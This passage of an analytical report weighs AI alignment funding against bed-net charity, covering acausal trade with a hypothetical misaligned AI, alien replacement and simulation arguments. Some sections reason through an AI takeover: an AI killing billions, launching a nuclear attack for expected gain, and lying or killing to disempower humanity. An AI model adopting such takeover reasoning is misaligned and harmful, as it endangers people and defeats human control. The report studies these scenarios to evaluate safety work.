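Soares doubts that worlds where alignment succeeds could offer enough to make the trade work. An AI that adds up planets across branches will discount those it receives in branches with very little weight. His threshold of 2^−75 is based on the size of the reachable universe, which contains very roughly 2^75 stars, or 4 × 10^22. If surviving branches have less than 2^−75 times the weight of failing ones, all their stars together are worth less to such an AI than one star in the failing branches.

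An AI would give up less by leaving humanity a planet than by leaving it a star, but the resulting delay may be a larger loss than the planet. An AI in a hurry might turn the whole Earth into factories for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Leaving people alive could slow the AI down, and because space is expanding, some galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Rival civilisations could also claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi assumes that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million.

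Dividing these costs by the relative weight of the surviving branches gives the share of their resources that survivors would have to pay.

| Surviving weight ÷ failing weight | Price of one star | Price of a year's delay, by Ord's figure | Price of a year's delay, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 × 10^21 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 4 × 10^16 | 0.02% | 1% |
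| 1 in a billion | 1 in 4 × 10^13 | 20% | More than they have |
| 2^−75 | Everything | More than they have | More than they have |

If alignment succeeds in a tenth of branches, the trade takes only a small share of the survivors' resources. If it succeeds in one in a billion, compensating the AI for a year's delay could take more than the survivors own, though they could easily compensate it for a star. The delay might be much shorter than a year, because the AI could build its factories on Mars and may want time to think before it launches probes it can't recall.

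The relevant weight also depends on when the surviving branches separated from ours. Soares thinks almost none of the people about to die in a takeover have close counterparts who survive. Branches that separated generations ago could contain far more survivors, but those survivors would have many more failed civilisations to rescue and might prefer to help people more like themselves.

Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of successful to failed civilisations matters. If one in ten of the civilisations that separated from ours 200 years ago succeeds, each successful one has nine others to save, however many there are. Greenblatt adds that many people over 50 would exist in both of two branches that separated 35 years ago, and they would probably care about the other versions of themselves and their families.

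### Knowing whom to save and what to pay

Soares also argued that survivors wouldn't know which civilisations had really died. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. Someone could easily invent an arrangement of molecules that looks right today, but would struggle to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Likewise, survivors could easily imagine a plausible failed civilisation, but almost none of the plausible ones would exist in any branch with much weight.

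Each yes-or-no question that the survivors can't answer doubles the number of candidates and so halves what they can pay for any one of them. Suppose one in a billion branches survives, which costs a factor of about 2^30, and 50 such questions remain. The survivors' whole universe would then buy

2^75 ÷ 2^(30 + 50) = 1/32 of a star.

Soares thought the number of unanswered questions could easily be 1,000.

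He conceded that this objection was wrong after he and Matolcsi began drafting terms for a bet on it. The survivors don't have to identify the civilisation that died. If they simulate one that never existed, the simulated AI still receives its reward, and a real AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has the same reason to spare its humans. Survivors could also wait until real aliens nearby were about to lose control of an AI, and use them instead of a simulation.

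The simulations still have to be convincing. Another commenter argued that if most of the simulated civilisations never occur naturally, a powerful enough reasoner could notice that its own world looks like one that does occur naturally. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard. The proposal therefore requires the AI to commit itself early, when it can take over the world but cannot yet tell whether it is in a simulation.

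Survivors also don't need to guess what a particular AI wants. Soares noted that some AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Say there are 1,000 equally likely goals, and each surviving civilisation picks one at random with a quantum measurement and gives ten planets to it. AIs with any given goal rule a thousandth of the failing worlds, by weight, and receive planets in a thousandth of the surviving ones. The thousandths cancel, so the offer is as good as it would be if every AI wanted paperclips. Matolcsi at first thought this argument needed the other branches to exist. He later deferred to Greenblatt, who thinks merely possible worlds are enough if the AI reasons updatelessly, meaning that it keeps to the plan it would have chosen before it knew which world was real. If there is only one world and the AI doesn't reason this way, the proposal can still rely on the AI's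 uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation.

Some goals would rule out a deal. An AI might want to do something so cruel with its ten planets that no decent civilisation would hand them over. The simulators could offer a substitute, such as robot foxes for an AI that wants to hunt foxes, but some AIs might reject everything humans were willing to give.

### Whether the winners would pay

Survivors might have better uses for their resources. Soares guesses that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people gain from being together. If so, splitting humanity between branches wastes value. A total utilitarian also loses by giving up ten planets that could be full of happy people to save one.

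Matolcsi answers that the utilitarians don't have to contribute. If alignment succeeds soon and the 8 billion people now alive divide the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. The one part in 10 million required in the table's first row would take the shares of 800 people. He criticizes anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children but would refuse to give up a billionth of the future to prevent it.

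It is harder to be sure that anyone will still want to keep the promise after a million safe years, because nobody alive today can bind their descendants or even their future selves. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever become rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult would probably honour a vow to spend one part in 100 million of their money that way. The commenter replied that such a fraction might feel much larger to people whose resources all go towards their ultimate goals.

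Other commenters warned against any firm promise, because agents known to make acausal deals might attract blackmail. Matolcsi now promises only to support the scheme if no serious new objection appears and the sacrifice required stays small.

Misaligned AIs could run simulations too. One that had already won might reward simulated AIs for ignoring humans, and if AIs usually win, it would have more resources to offer than humans would. But running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards, and most AIs would value Earth no more than any other planet. Humans would give up many planets for it, so AIs may find it hard to offer more than humans do.

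Soares still expects the outcome to be strange. Once aliens can buy humans from an AI, some buyers may not be kind and might want copies of human minds for other purposes. The survivors could also recreate the dead in their own world instead of buying them. Matolcsi would give ten planets for people left alive on Earth but only two for digital copies, since he wants his friends and their children to go on living physically. A donor who doesn't care about that difference may think survivors could recreate the dead with fewer resources than trade would take.

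### Insurance among civilisations

Greenblatt suggests a broader arrangement, in which civilisations that don't yet know whether they will solve alignment insure one another. In his example, there are three inhabited planets, and each has an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. Everyone wants to avoid dying enough to give up a thousandth of their future resources. They agree that any planet that succeeds will pay the AIs on the others to spare their inhabitants. People on a given planet then die only if all three planets fail, so their chance of survival rises from 50% to

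1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

The insurance is worth less if the planets tend to fail together. If there is a 50% chance that all three share the same fate, and otherwise the risks are independent, the chance of survival is about 69%.

Soares expects real failures to be highly correlated, and he doubts that competent civilisations would join an insurance pool with civilisations that are likely to fail. People don't buy cancer insurance jointly with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. A civilisation that thought a little harder could work out that it was likely to succeed, and would then look for a better deal.

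Greenblatt answers that everyone would want to sign before doing that thinking, just as people buy life insurance while they are young and healthy. He also thinks the pool needs very few winners. Even if the risk of takeover is around 85%, he would expect more than one in 1,000 civilisations in a similar position to succeed. Each winner would then have at most 999 others to save, and if every rescue used one part in 100 million of the winner's resources, the total would be about one part in 100,000.

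A civilisation where alignment succeeded must still keep its side of the bargain after learning that it didn't need the insurance. This requires the same updateless reasoning that leads someone to hand over $100 after losing a coin toss, and DiGiovanni's objection applies here too. The civilisation may see no reason to honour a bargain that no longer benefits it. It might do so out of kindness, and the people it saved would be no worse off, but the bargain would not be the reason they were saved.

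### Why the trade can't replace alignment work

Matolcsi says his proposal doesn't guarantee safety. An AI might not take simulation arguments seriously, just as some shrewd politicians wouldn't. It might also kill a great many people before it has taken control.

He would reduce the ten-planet payment in proportion to how many people the AI killed, so killing one billion out of 8 billion would cost it 1.25 planets. Suppose the AI is 99% sure it is simulated, and a nuclear attack would raise its chance of conquering the real universe by one in a million. The attack gains it

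0.01 × 0.000001 × 4 × 10^22 = 4 × 10^14 stars

in expectation. No payment of a few planets could compete with that. Greenblatt likewise thinks it would cost far more to change how an AI takes over than to change what it does afterwards. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and Matolcsi endorses his summary.

Even if the bargain works perfectly, it saves only Earth, and the AI keeps everything else. Matolcsi calls this a huge tragedy for anyone who thinks more resources can create more value, so he wants people to keep trying to prevent a takeover by ordinary means. In his post, he mainly argues against claiming that there is a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone.

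The trade also requires some worlds to solve alignment. One commenter described it as a multiplier on success that leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. For example, a world that solves alignment might be worth 100 and one that fails 0. If the first gives up 0.1 to rescue some of what the second would lose, they might be worth 99.9 and 1, so solving alignment is still far better.

That is correct about the ranking, but R depends on the size of the gap. For a donor who counts only people alive now, the gap is the number of people a takeover would kill. If the trade saves half of them, it halves the gap.

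Trade could make alignment work more valuable if successful worlds were rare enough. Suppose each successful civilisation uses 0.1% of its universe for rescues, and each rescue takes one five-billionth of that universe, so that each success can save 5 million other civilisations. If there were more than 5 million failures for each success, one more success would rescue about another 5 million Earths. But with a 5% risk of takeover in every branch, there are already 19 successes for each failure, so one more would rescue nobody who wouldn't be rescued anyway.

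### The effect on R

Let s be the share of people whom the AI would spare because of the trade, given that a takeover happens. Alignment work now prevents only the remaining deaths, so for a donor who counts only people alive today,

R = 4.4 × (1 − s).

If s is 50%, R falls to 2.2. R reaches 1 when s is about 77%, and nets are the better choice if s is any higher. Nets also become slightly more valuable, because fewer of the children they save would later die in a takeover.

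For a donor who counts future generations, the effect depends on where those generations would live. The figure of 550 assumed 10 billion lives per century, all of which could fit on Earth. An AI that kept its promise would preserve that future as well, and R would fall in the same proportion. If nearly all later lives depend on settling space, the AI takes almost everything that matters to this donor. At that rate of 10 billion per century, a billion years on Earth would hold 10^17 lives, which is one part in 10 trillion of the 10^30 that some donors hope for.

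| What the donor counts | No trade | Trade spares half | Trade spares 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Future generations too, all on Earth | 550 | 275 | 55 |
| Future generations too, nearly all in space | 550 | 548 | 546 |

These reductions are correct only if life under the AI is as good as life without a takeover. If a spared person loses a fifth of what makes life good because humanity no longer controls its future, the first row's R at s = 50% is about 2.6 instead of 2.2.

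A donor should probably set s well below 90%. The trade may not prevent deaths during the takeover. It is also weakest if alignment is so hard that nearly every similar civilisation fails, which is when a takeover here is most likely. If a donor's 5% estimate was already the risk that AI kills everyone, after allowing for reasons it might spare people, then it includes the trade and the donor shouldn't subtract it again.

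## Whether other civilisations would use the space we leave

If humanity dies out, aliens may eventually settle some of the space that our descendants would have had. A donor with universe-wide values should count whatever good the aliens do there. This report has so far left that good out by counting any galaxy that humanity never settles as wasted.

### How much of the loss others replace

Let f be the share of humanity's future space that other civilisations would use if humanity died out. Let k be the value of what they would do with it, relative to what humanity would do. The share of value lost is

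1 − f × k.

Suppose aliens would settle all of this space but do only half as much good with it as we would. Then f is 1, k is 0.5, and extinction loses half of the value. If they would settle only half of the space, f falls to 0.5 and extinction loses 75% of the value.

Aliens make up for part of our loss only if our survival would have kept them out. If humanity stays on Earth and dies out after 10,000 years, aliens who arrive in a billion years will find the space empty whatever happens with AI this century, so f is 0. The argument therefore matters only to donors who expect humanity to spread widely and last a very long time.

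### Reaching a galaxy first and being the only one to reach it

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) simulates civilisations that spread through space at 80% of the speed of light. On average, humanity gets to only 5% of the space within its reach before anyone else does. If humanity weren't there, others would eventually settle 64% of that 5%, and the rest would stay empty.

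Of 1,000 galaxies that our descendants could reach, aliens would already have settled 950. Humanity would be first to the other 50. If we never settled those, aliens would later reach 32 of them, and no one would reach the remaining 18. Human extinction would therefore mean a loss of 50 galaxies to a donor who gives no weight to what aliens do, but only 18 to one who values their use of space as much as ours. This makes f 32 ÷ 50, or 0.64.

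A donor who had assumed humanity would get the whole reachable universe should also divide their estimate of future lives by 20. Finnveden considers this correction minor, because guesses about the size of the future differ by far more than a factor of 20. The simulation also assumes that whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. If latecomers could take galaxies by force, the two sides might go to war over the 32 that both want.

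### What models of expanding civilisations imply about f

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of alien expansion, which tries to explain why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe. The model assumes that life must get through n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to T^n. With the paper's middle estimate of n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2^6, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some stars last thousands of times longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours.

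Hanson and colleagues explain this by a deadline for new civilisations to appear. "Grabby" civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising inside it. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before grabby civilisations filled the universe. We don't see them because they expand so quickly that their ships would arrive soon after their light. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this model f is close to 1, because the universe fills up with or without humanity.

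Finnveden's lower figure is based on two pieces of evidence. About 1.74 × 10^16 planets were near enough and old enough for a civilisation from one of them to have reached our galaxy by now, and apparently none has. Civilisations that spread between galaxies must therefore be rare.

The other evidence is our own existence, which under the self-indication assumption favours hypotheses with more observers in our position. If civilisations arise ten times as often, ten times as many planets contain someone like us, so the assumption favours universes where civilisations are common. Together, the two considerations suggest that each planet has a chance of about 3.9 × 10^−17 of producing a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. At that rate, we should expect about 0.7 such civilisations to have reached us already, with about a 50% chance that none would have.

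Changing the assumptions about planets and travel only moved f between 0.49 and 0.81. The self-indication assumption matters more. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) doesn't use it and finds a large probability that there is little or no alien life. In that case f could be near 0.

A donor who follows EDT and adds up value across the universe can reach Finnveden's result without accepting the self-indication assumption. Even if they think aliens are probably rare, they should act largely as if aliens are common, because copies of the donor would then also be common and the donor's choice would affect more. Distant copies don't simply cancel here, because they change which kind of universe the donor should plan for.

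*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook 2022, Center on Long-Term Risk) compares these approaches in a single model. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1%. If we instead reason as though we were picked at random from all the civilisations at our stage that actually exist, the chance is about 85%, and f can hardly be above 0.15.

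Cook thinks that Hanson's team implicitly reasoned in the second way, but his model doesn't reproduce their result. In his model, the main explanation for our early arrival is that planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, so no deadline is needed. If such planets were suitable, Cook's model would also predict expanding aliens. Whether they are suitable is partly a question for astronomers, since many of them orbit dim red stars and may be exposed to violent flares.

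Aliens might also spread without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand quietly, unlike the visible expansion in Hanson's model. A survey found no obvious galaxies whose inhabitants had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, but this doesn't rule out machines that use much less energy. If quiet civilisations are common, f could be high even though the sky looks empty.

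The replacements might come from Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that another animal species could develop a civilisation after us. On Ord's figure, the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion per year, so a delay of 100 million years would put only about 2% of it out of range. Complex life can survive on Earth for roughly another billion years. But if human-level intelligence was one of the hard steps, evolution probably won't produce it here again.

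### How good their use of the space would be

The value of k depends on the donor's moral views as well as on facts about aliens. A donor who wants as many happy beings as possible, of any species, might put k near 1 if intelligent creatures tend to reach similar values when they think carefully. A donor who mainly wants human art, relationships and traditions to continue might put it near 0.

If f is 0.64, extinction loses 36% of the value it would lose in an empty universe when k is 1, and 68% when k is 0.5. If the donor expects aliens to do as much harm as humans would do good, k is −1 and extinction loses 1.64 times as much. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad overall could still want humanity to survive if they expect alien settlement to be at least 1.6 times as bad.

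ECL can also raise k, because it gives the donor a reason to value what aliens want. If our neighbours inherit our space after we die out, a civilisation with our values may inherit the space of aliens who died out somewhere else. But Finnveden (2023) would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to care about random aliens' values more than half as much as our own. If we care at most half as much, our extinction would lose at least half of the value even if aliens were certain to settle all of our space. He therefore thinks this consideration is unlikely to halve the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI.

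Maxime Riché puts k much higher in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). He says that earlier research had barely compared how much good different civilisations would do. He guesses that aliens would produce 95–99% as much value as we would from the same resources, mostly because we know too little about the distant future to say that humanity is unusual. However, his 80% interval runs from 25% to 200%, so the guess is a weak basis for a decision.

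Aliens may also lose control of their own AI systems, and a donor who worries that alignment is hard should expect other civilisations to find it hard too. If half of the civilisations that spread through space are misaligned AIs that replaced their makers and do nothing of value, then k is at most 0.5, even for a donor who thinks the makers were as good as us.

### Why an AI takeover differs from extinction

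A pandemic that kills everyone leaves the galaxies for somebody else. A misaligned AI that kills everyone may settle them itself and keep the aliens out, just as humanity would have done. Let m be the value of what the AI does with the space, relative to what humanity would do. The two losses are

- extinction with no successor: 1 − f × k
- takeover by an AI that spreads: 1 − m.

The size of f no longer matters in the second case. If f is 0.64, k is 0.5 and m is 0, extinction loses 68% of the value and takeover loses all of it. For a donor who thinks aliens would use the space well, an AI that spreads can be worse than extinction.

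An AI that took over wouldn't always spread into space. Killing everyone may require less ability than surviving afterwards without human workers, and developers may train AI systems not to care about their own survival. An AI that destroyed humanity and then broke down would leave the space open to other civilisations.

### Existence neutrality

*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* (Riché, 2025) builds these ideas into a model. Riché's "existence neutrality hypothesis" is that it makes little difference whether humanity creates a space-faring civilisation. He estimates f at 0.84 by measuring areas on one of Cook's charts, and uses a cautious 0.90 for k. Multiplying them gives 0.756, which he rounds to 0.75.

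In the model, Earth produces a space-faring civilisation with probability S, and this civilisation is aligned with probability a. An aligned one is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. If Earth produces neither, aliens take over the space and create value C, which is 0.75 times the average value of a civilisation from Earth. The total is

S × a + (1 − S) × C.

On his optimistic assumptions, alignment has a 50% chance of success, aligned civilisations always spread and misaligned AIs spread half the time. S is then 0.75, a is two-thirds and C is 0.5. The table shows how much good each kind of work does by producing the same small change in probability.

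| Aim of the work | Nobody replaces us | Others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Making it likelier that Earth's civilisation spreads, for example by preventing pandemics | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Making it likelier that a civilisation from Earth is aligned, if one spreads | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting the effort equally between these two aims | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to spread | 0 | 0.50 |

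If other civilisations would use the space we leave, preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its value, while improving alignment loses none. Riché thinks present AI safety work resembles the equal split, which loses 30%. The work in the last row, which is worthless if nobody else would use the space, now does half as much good as the work in the second row.

These figures treat a small change in any of the probabilities as equally easy to achieve, which is probably wrong. Riché also calculates a version in which probabilities close to 0 or 1 are harder to move. He mentions the unlikely possibility that some safety work could do harm. Controls that stop a weak AI from killing everyone might leave time for a stronger AI to take over and spread through space, which would be worse if aliens would otherwise have used that space.

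The result depends heavily on decision theory. The 0.84 figure includes the donor's exact copies, as EDT does. Under CDT, the hypothesis that others would take most of our space looks mostly false. One reader also objected that humanity's future could go in many directions and we can influence which one, while we can't improve what aliens do. This is a reason to value humanity's survival more than a comparison of averages would suggest, as long as later generations can still influence that direction.

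### Whether the AI's own future could have value

Riché set m to 0, but a misaligned AI can still have value. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. An AI that doesn't try to do this might still have experiences that matter, or want things that are worth wanting.

Christiano rejects the view that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, but he thinks some unaligned AIs might make good successors. For example, people who expected to fail at alignment could simulate the evolution of another intelligent species and hand the universe to it. If that species would have done the same for us had our positions been reversed, helping it might be part of a policy that benefits both. A critic replied that anyone willing to do this must be hoping that the species has roughly human values,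 which would make it more or less aligned. The critic uses "aligned" more broadly than Christiano does, but anyone handing over the universe would still have to guess how good the species' values are.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic about ordinary misaligned systems. It argues that real ones may be conscious and have more varied aims than the AI people tend to picture, which only wants paperclips. Most people aren't utilitarians, so a future under human control might also create much less happiness than it could. The article concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could be about zero. It considers the work much more clearly good for anyone who prioritises people alive now or the survival of our species.

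One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects people who reflect carefully on their values to become more altruistic, but grants that neither this nor the commenter's other points make a strong case that unaligned AI is less morally valuable. The way an AI gains power is also evidence about its values. Finnveden, quoted by Riché, observes that AIs are more likely to disempower humanity if they are willing to lie, steal and kill. Developers will probably have trained them not to do these things, so a takeover would suggest that this training failed. So even if an average AI has decent values, the donor needs to consider the values of those that take over.

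ECL provides another possible reason to give the AI's values some weight, which is that many distant AIs might share those values and might help ours in return. Finnveden is less sure of this than of cooperation with aliens, and he thinks it is unlikely to halve the value of preventing misalignment. In principle, developers could also try to make any AI that ends up misaligned want things that distant AIs would approve of, but nobody knows how to do this.

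### The effect on R

R stays at 4.4 for a donor who counts only people alive now, because aliens who arrive in a billion years can't save any of them. R is also unchanged, at 550, for a donor who expects future generations to remain on Earth for a few thousand years.

For a donor who expects nearly all future people to live in space, let e be the share of AI catastrophes after which the AI doesn't spread. Then

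R = 4.4 + 545.6 × (1 − e × f × k − (1 − e) × m).

| Assumptions | R |
|---|---|
| The AI always spreads and does nothing of value | 550 |
| It spreads half the time; f is 0.64 and k is 0.5 | 463 |
| Riché's optimistic case, in which it spreads half the time and aliens create half the value of an aligned future | 414 |
| It always spreads, and its future is worth 10% of ours | 495 |
| It always spreads, and its future is worth 50% of ours | 277 |

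Replacement by aliens therefore lowers R by at most about a quarter on these figures, much less than it lowers the value of preventing a pandemic that kills everyone. Replacement matters more to a donor choosing between alignment work and pandemic prevention than to one choosing between alignment work and nets. The value of the AI's own future could matter more than replacement, because if m were close to 1, almost all of the benefit to future generations would disappear and R would fall towards 4.4.

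## Whether living in a simulation favours near-term help

The civilisations that fill space might use some of their computers to simulate history, including the history of planets like ours. If they run enough of these simulations, most people who think they live on Earth in the early twenty-first century are simulated. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) lists five claims that together imply you are probably simulated: computers can simulate conscious minds, technology will keep advancing, many advanced civilisations don't destroy themselves, many of them want to run simulations, and if simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, you probably live in a simulation.

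Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) that near-term help works in every copy of our world, while efforts to shape the long-term future work only in the unsimulated ones. A simulation that covers a few decades of our history still contains children whom bed nets can save from malaria. It probably doesn't contain the billions of years that would follow if humanity settled space, because simulating them would take enormous computing power.

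### Why the size of the future cancels

Suppose humanity's future will hold F lives if it goes well, and a share s of them will belong to people in simulations of our own period. Each simulation needs 8 billion people, so there will be sF ÷ 8 billion simulations. If a donor saves one life, and every copy of the donor does the same, they save

sF ÷ 8 billion lives

in the simulations, plus one on the real Earth. If the donor instead raises the chance of that future by p, the expected gain is pF lives. Leaving out the single real life, the long-term option is better by a factor of

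pF ÷ (sF ÷ 8 billion) = 8 billion × p ÷ s.

F has dropped out. A larger future makes long-term work more valuable, but it also pays for more simulations in which near-term help works.

If p is 10^−12 and s is 10^−6, long-term work is 8,000 times as good as near-term help. Near-term help is better if s is above 0.008, meaning that more than 0.8% of all future lives are in simulations of our period. The next table uses the same p and s but includes the one real life.

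| Lives in the future | Long-term advantage without simulations | Long-term advantage with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 100,000 | 7,400 |
| 10^20 | 100 million | 8,000 |
| 10^30 | 10^18 | 8,000 |

Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, so he compares different projects. His near-term example is turning lawns into gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, and his long-term example is persuading people that detailed simulations of ecosystems are wrong. He makes three guesses:

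- Influencing a future digital mind matters 10,000 times as much as influencing a present one, on average, because a few future minds might have extremely intense experiences.
- Doing good in the far future is 1,000 times harder. A factor of ten comes from not knowing whether an act will help or harm, and a factor of 100 from later generations undoing it.
- One-millionth of all future experience takes place in simulations of planets that are about to settle space.

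Long-term work then comes out ahead by a factor of 10,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10^−6, or 10 million. If there were no simulations and the future were 10^30 times the size of the present, the factor would be 10^31. Tomasik thinks long-term work is probably still better, but he doesn't trust the guesses enough to be sure. He adds that people who want to prevent extinction might use a smaller penalty than 1,000, since later generations are less likely to undo their work.

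### Putting alignment work into the formula

On the earlier assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk of takeover by 0.01 percentage points, the $5,500 that saves one life with nets would cut it by 5.5 × 10^−10. Using this as p gives

8 billion × 5.5 × 10^−10 ÷ s = 4.4 ÷ s.

The 4.4 is R for a donor who counts only people alive now. Because s can't be more than 1, alignment work stays at least 4.4 times as good as nets for a donor who expects a very large future, however much of that future consists of simulations. Nets could be better only if alignment work saved fewer of the people alive today than nets did, as in the example with p = 10^−12, where it saved 0.008 living people for each one that nets saved.

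This lower limit assumes that our future would be about as large as those of the civilisations that simulate us. If humanity stays on Earth while alien civilisations simulate many copies of us, R can fall much further.

### Deciding for every copy, or guessing which one you are

Suppose there are 999 simulated Earths for each real one. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a donor's choice is evidence about what all 1,000 copies of the donor do. If they all buy bed nets, they save 1,000 times as many lives as one donor would, but if they all fund alignment work, only the one on the real Earth affects a long future.

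Under CDT, the donor affects only one Earth but doesn't know which. One approach is to use the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as though they had been picked at random from everyone in their position. The donor then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the real Earth, so the long-term value of alignment work falls by a factor of 1,000, while the value of nets doesn't change. Tomasik shows that both methods give the same ratio. He gets the same ratio again when the simulated people all differ from one another and from anyone real, because the donor can still assign a probability to being each of those people. The result therefore doesn't require the copies to choose alike, provided the donor is willing to assign these probabilities.

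The two methods give different answers when the donor doubts that anyone will run simulations. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 99% chance that no one will run any and a 1% chance that s is 10^−4. Suppose also that the future holds 10^30 lives and that p is 10^−12.

| | Nets save | Alignment work gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, counting all copies | 1.25 × 10^14 lives | 10^18 lives | 8,000 |
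| CDT with self-sampling | 1 life | About 10^18 lives | About 10^18 |

Under EDT, the donor can use the average value of s, which is 10^−6, so the argument doesn't require anyone to think they probably live in a simulation. Under CDT with self-sampling, the 99% chance that there are no simulations preserves almost all of the long-term value, so the size of the future matters again. Under CDT with the self-indication assumption, the figure returns to 8,000, because that assumption gives more weight to worlds with many copies.

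Tomasik raises much the same objection on his website, Reducing Suffering. If there is any reasonable chance that our influence doesn't shrink as the future grows, the far future dominates again. The entrepreneur Michael Vassar illustrated the point by saying that although most people who think they are Napoleon are in mental hospitals, you should still act like Napoleon if you think you are, because your actions matter so much if you're right. Tomasik answers that if you are deciding for all the supposed Napoleons at once, the ones in hospital matter too. He also calls the objection a fanatical kind of wager.

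### How common the simulations are

We have very little evidence about s. Tomasik guesses one in a million, assuming that 0.01% of future experience goes into simulations of the past and that 1% of those simulations cover a civilisation at our stage. He thinks the true share could be close to 100% or below 10^−15. It's unlikely to be zero, because at least a few people would probably value accurate ancestor simulations for their own sake. But most of the characters people have simulated so far live in video games, whose worlds look nothing like our history.

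In *Summary*, an explanation of the philosopher Teruji Thomas's work on the subject, Harris notes that the simulation argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber others. Carlsmith (2022) adds in *A Stranger Priority* that if we aren't in a simulation, simulations of people like us are probably rare. One possible reason is that civilisations like ours rarely become advanced enough to run them, so even a donor who is sure of not being simulated may have to expect a smaller future.

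Many simulations might include only a few people. The economist Robin Hanson imagines a future customer ordering a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium so that they can attend it. The computer simulates the guests and perhaps some people outside the window, but nobody in Africa. A donation made in this simulation saves no one, whether it goes to bed nets or alignment work, so simulations like this don't change R. They do give donors slightly more reason to be kind to the people around them.

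### Whether the copies count

A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance that simulated people are conscious should divide the value of saving them by ten. But most people in a very large future would probably be digital too, so the value of that future also falls tenfold, and the ratio of long-term to near-term value stays at 8,000. It rises to 80,000 only if future people are mostly biological.

Doubts about whether duplicate lives count separately favour alignment work more clearly. If 1,000 identical copies of a child matter no more than one, the value of bed nets falls by a factor of 1,000, while the value of a varied future falls only a little. Tomasik rejects this view of duplicates. He also expects separate simulations to differ in small details, such as whether a particular neuron fires, which needn't change what anyone decides.

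A stranger worry is that saving simulated lives might leave less computing power for other simulations. If the simulators have a fixed amount and use all of it on minds, an extra person in every simulation means fewer simulations, and the total number of people stays the same. Tomasik discusses the reverse problem, in which reducing wildlife makes room for more simulated Earths. He suggests that 99% of the computing might go to lifeless things like soil and weather, in which case only about 1% of the extra life from bed nets would be lost elsewhere.

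### When the simulations end

Tomasik gives several reasons to expect simulations to be short. Simulators can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one. Simulating a civilisation that built planet-sized computers would take at least as much computing power as those computers provide. Most computer processes and companies are also short-lived.

Long simulations would make alignment work more valuable. If there are two simulations, each with a future one-fifth as large as the real one, alignment work affects 1.4 futures instead of one, while nets work in three places. This effect is limited, because a civilisation can't simulate more future than it has the computing power for. Carlsmith adds that people in long simulations might run simulations of their own, and the same argument would then apply to those.

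For a donor who counts only people alive now, the important question is whether the simulations run long enough for an AI takeover to happen. Simulators might well stop just before then, since powerful AI would make the simulation far more expensive. Alignment work would save nobody in those simulations. If nearly all copies are simulated and a share q of the simulations continue through the period when a takeover could happen, then

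R = 4.4 × q.

Bed nets save more lives than alignment work in expectation if q, the probability that the simulation runs long, is below 23%. But nets also do less good in a simulation that stops early. If a saved child would live 60 more years in a long simulation but only ten in a short one, and the average person saved by alignment work would live another 40, then counting years of life instead of lives saved lowers the break-even q to about 8%.

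### Simulators with an interest in AI

What happens in a simulation might also affect the world outside it. Davidson (2026) argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that a civilisation that wanted to trade with others it can't contact would simulate our period, because it comes shortly before people can make lasting deals. Any simulation of this period would reveal who ends up with power after advanced AI, what they value and whether they would trade. Even someone who ran one for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted it.

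If Davidson is right, alignment work might matter inside simulations too. Simulators who see humans keep control of their AI might decide to use some real resources for things humans value. Those resources would come out of the simulators' own futures, which limits the effect. If they devote a share t of those futures to this, the donor's copies together gain at most p × tF, compared with pF from work on the real Earth. A t of 10% would raise the ratio from 8,000 to 8,800, and even a t of 100% would only double it.

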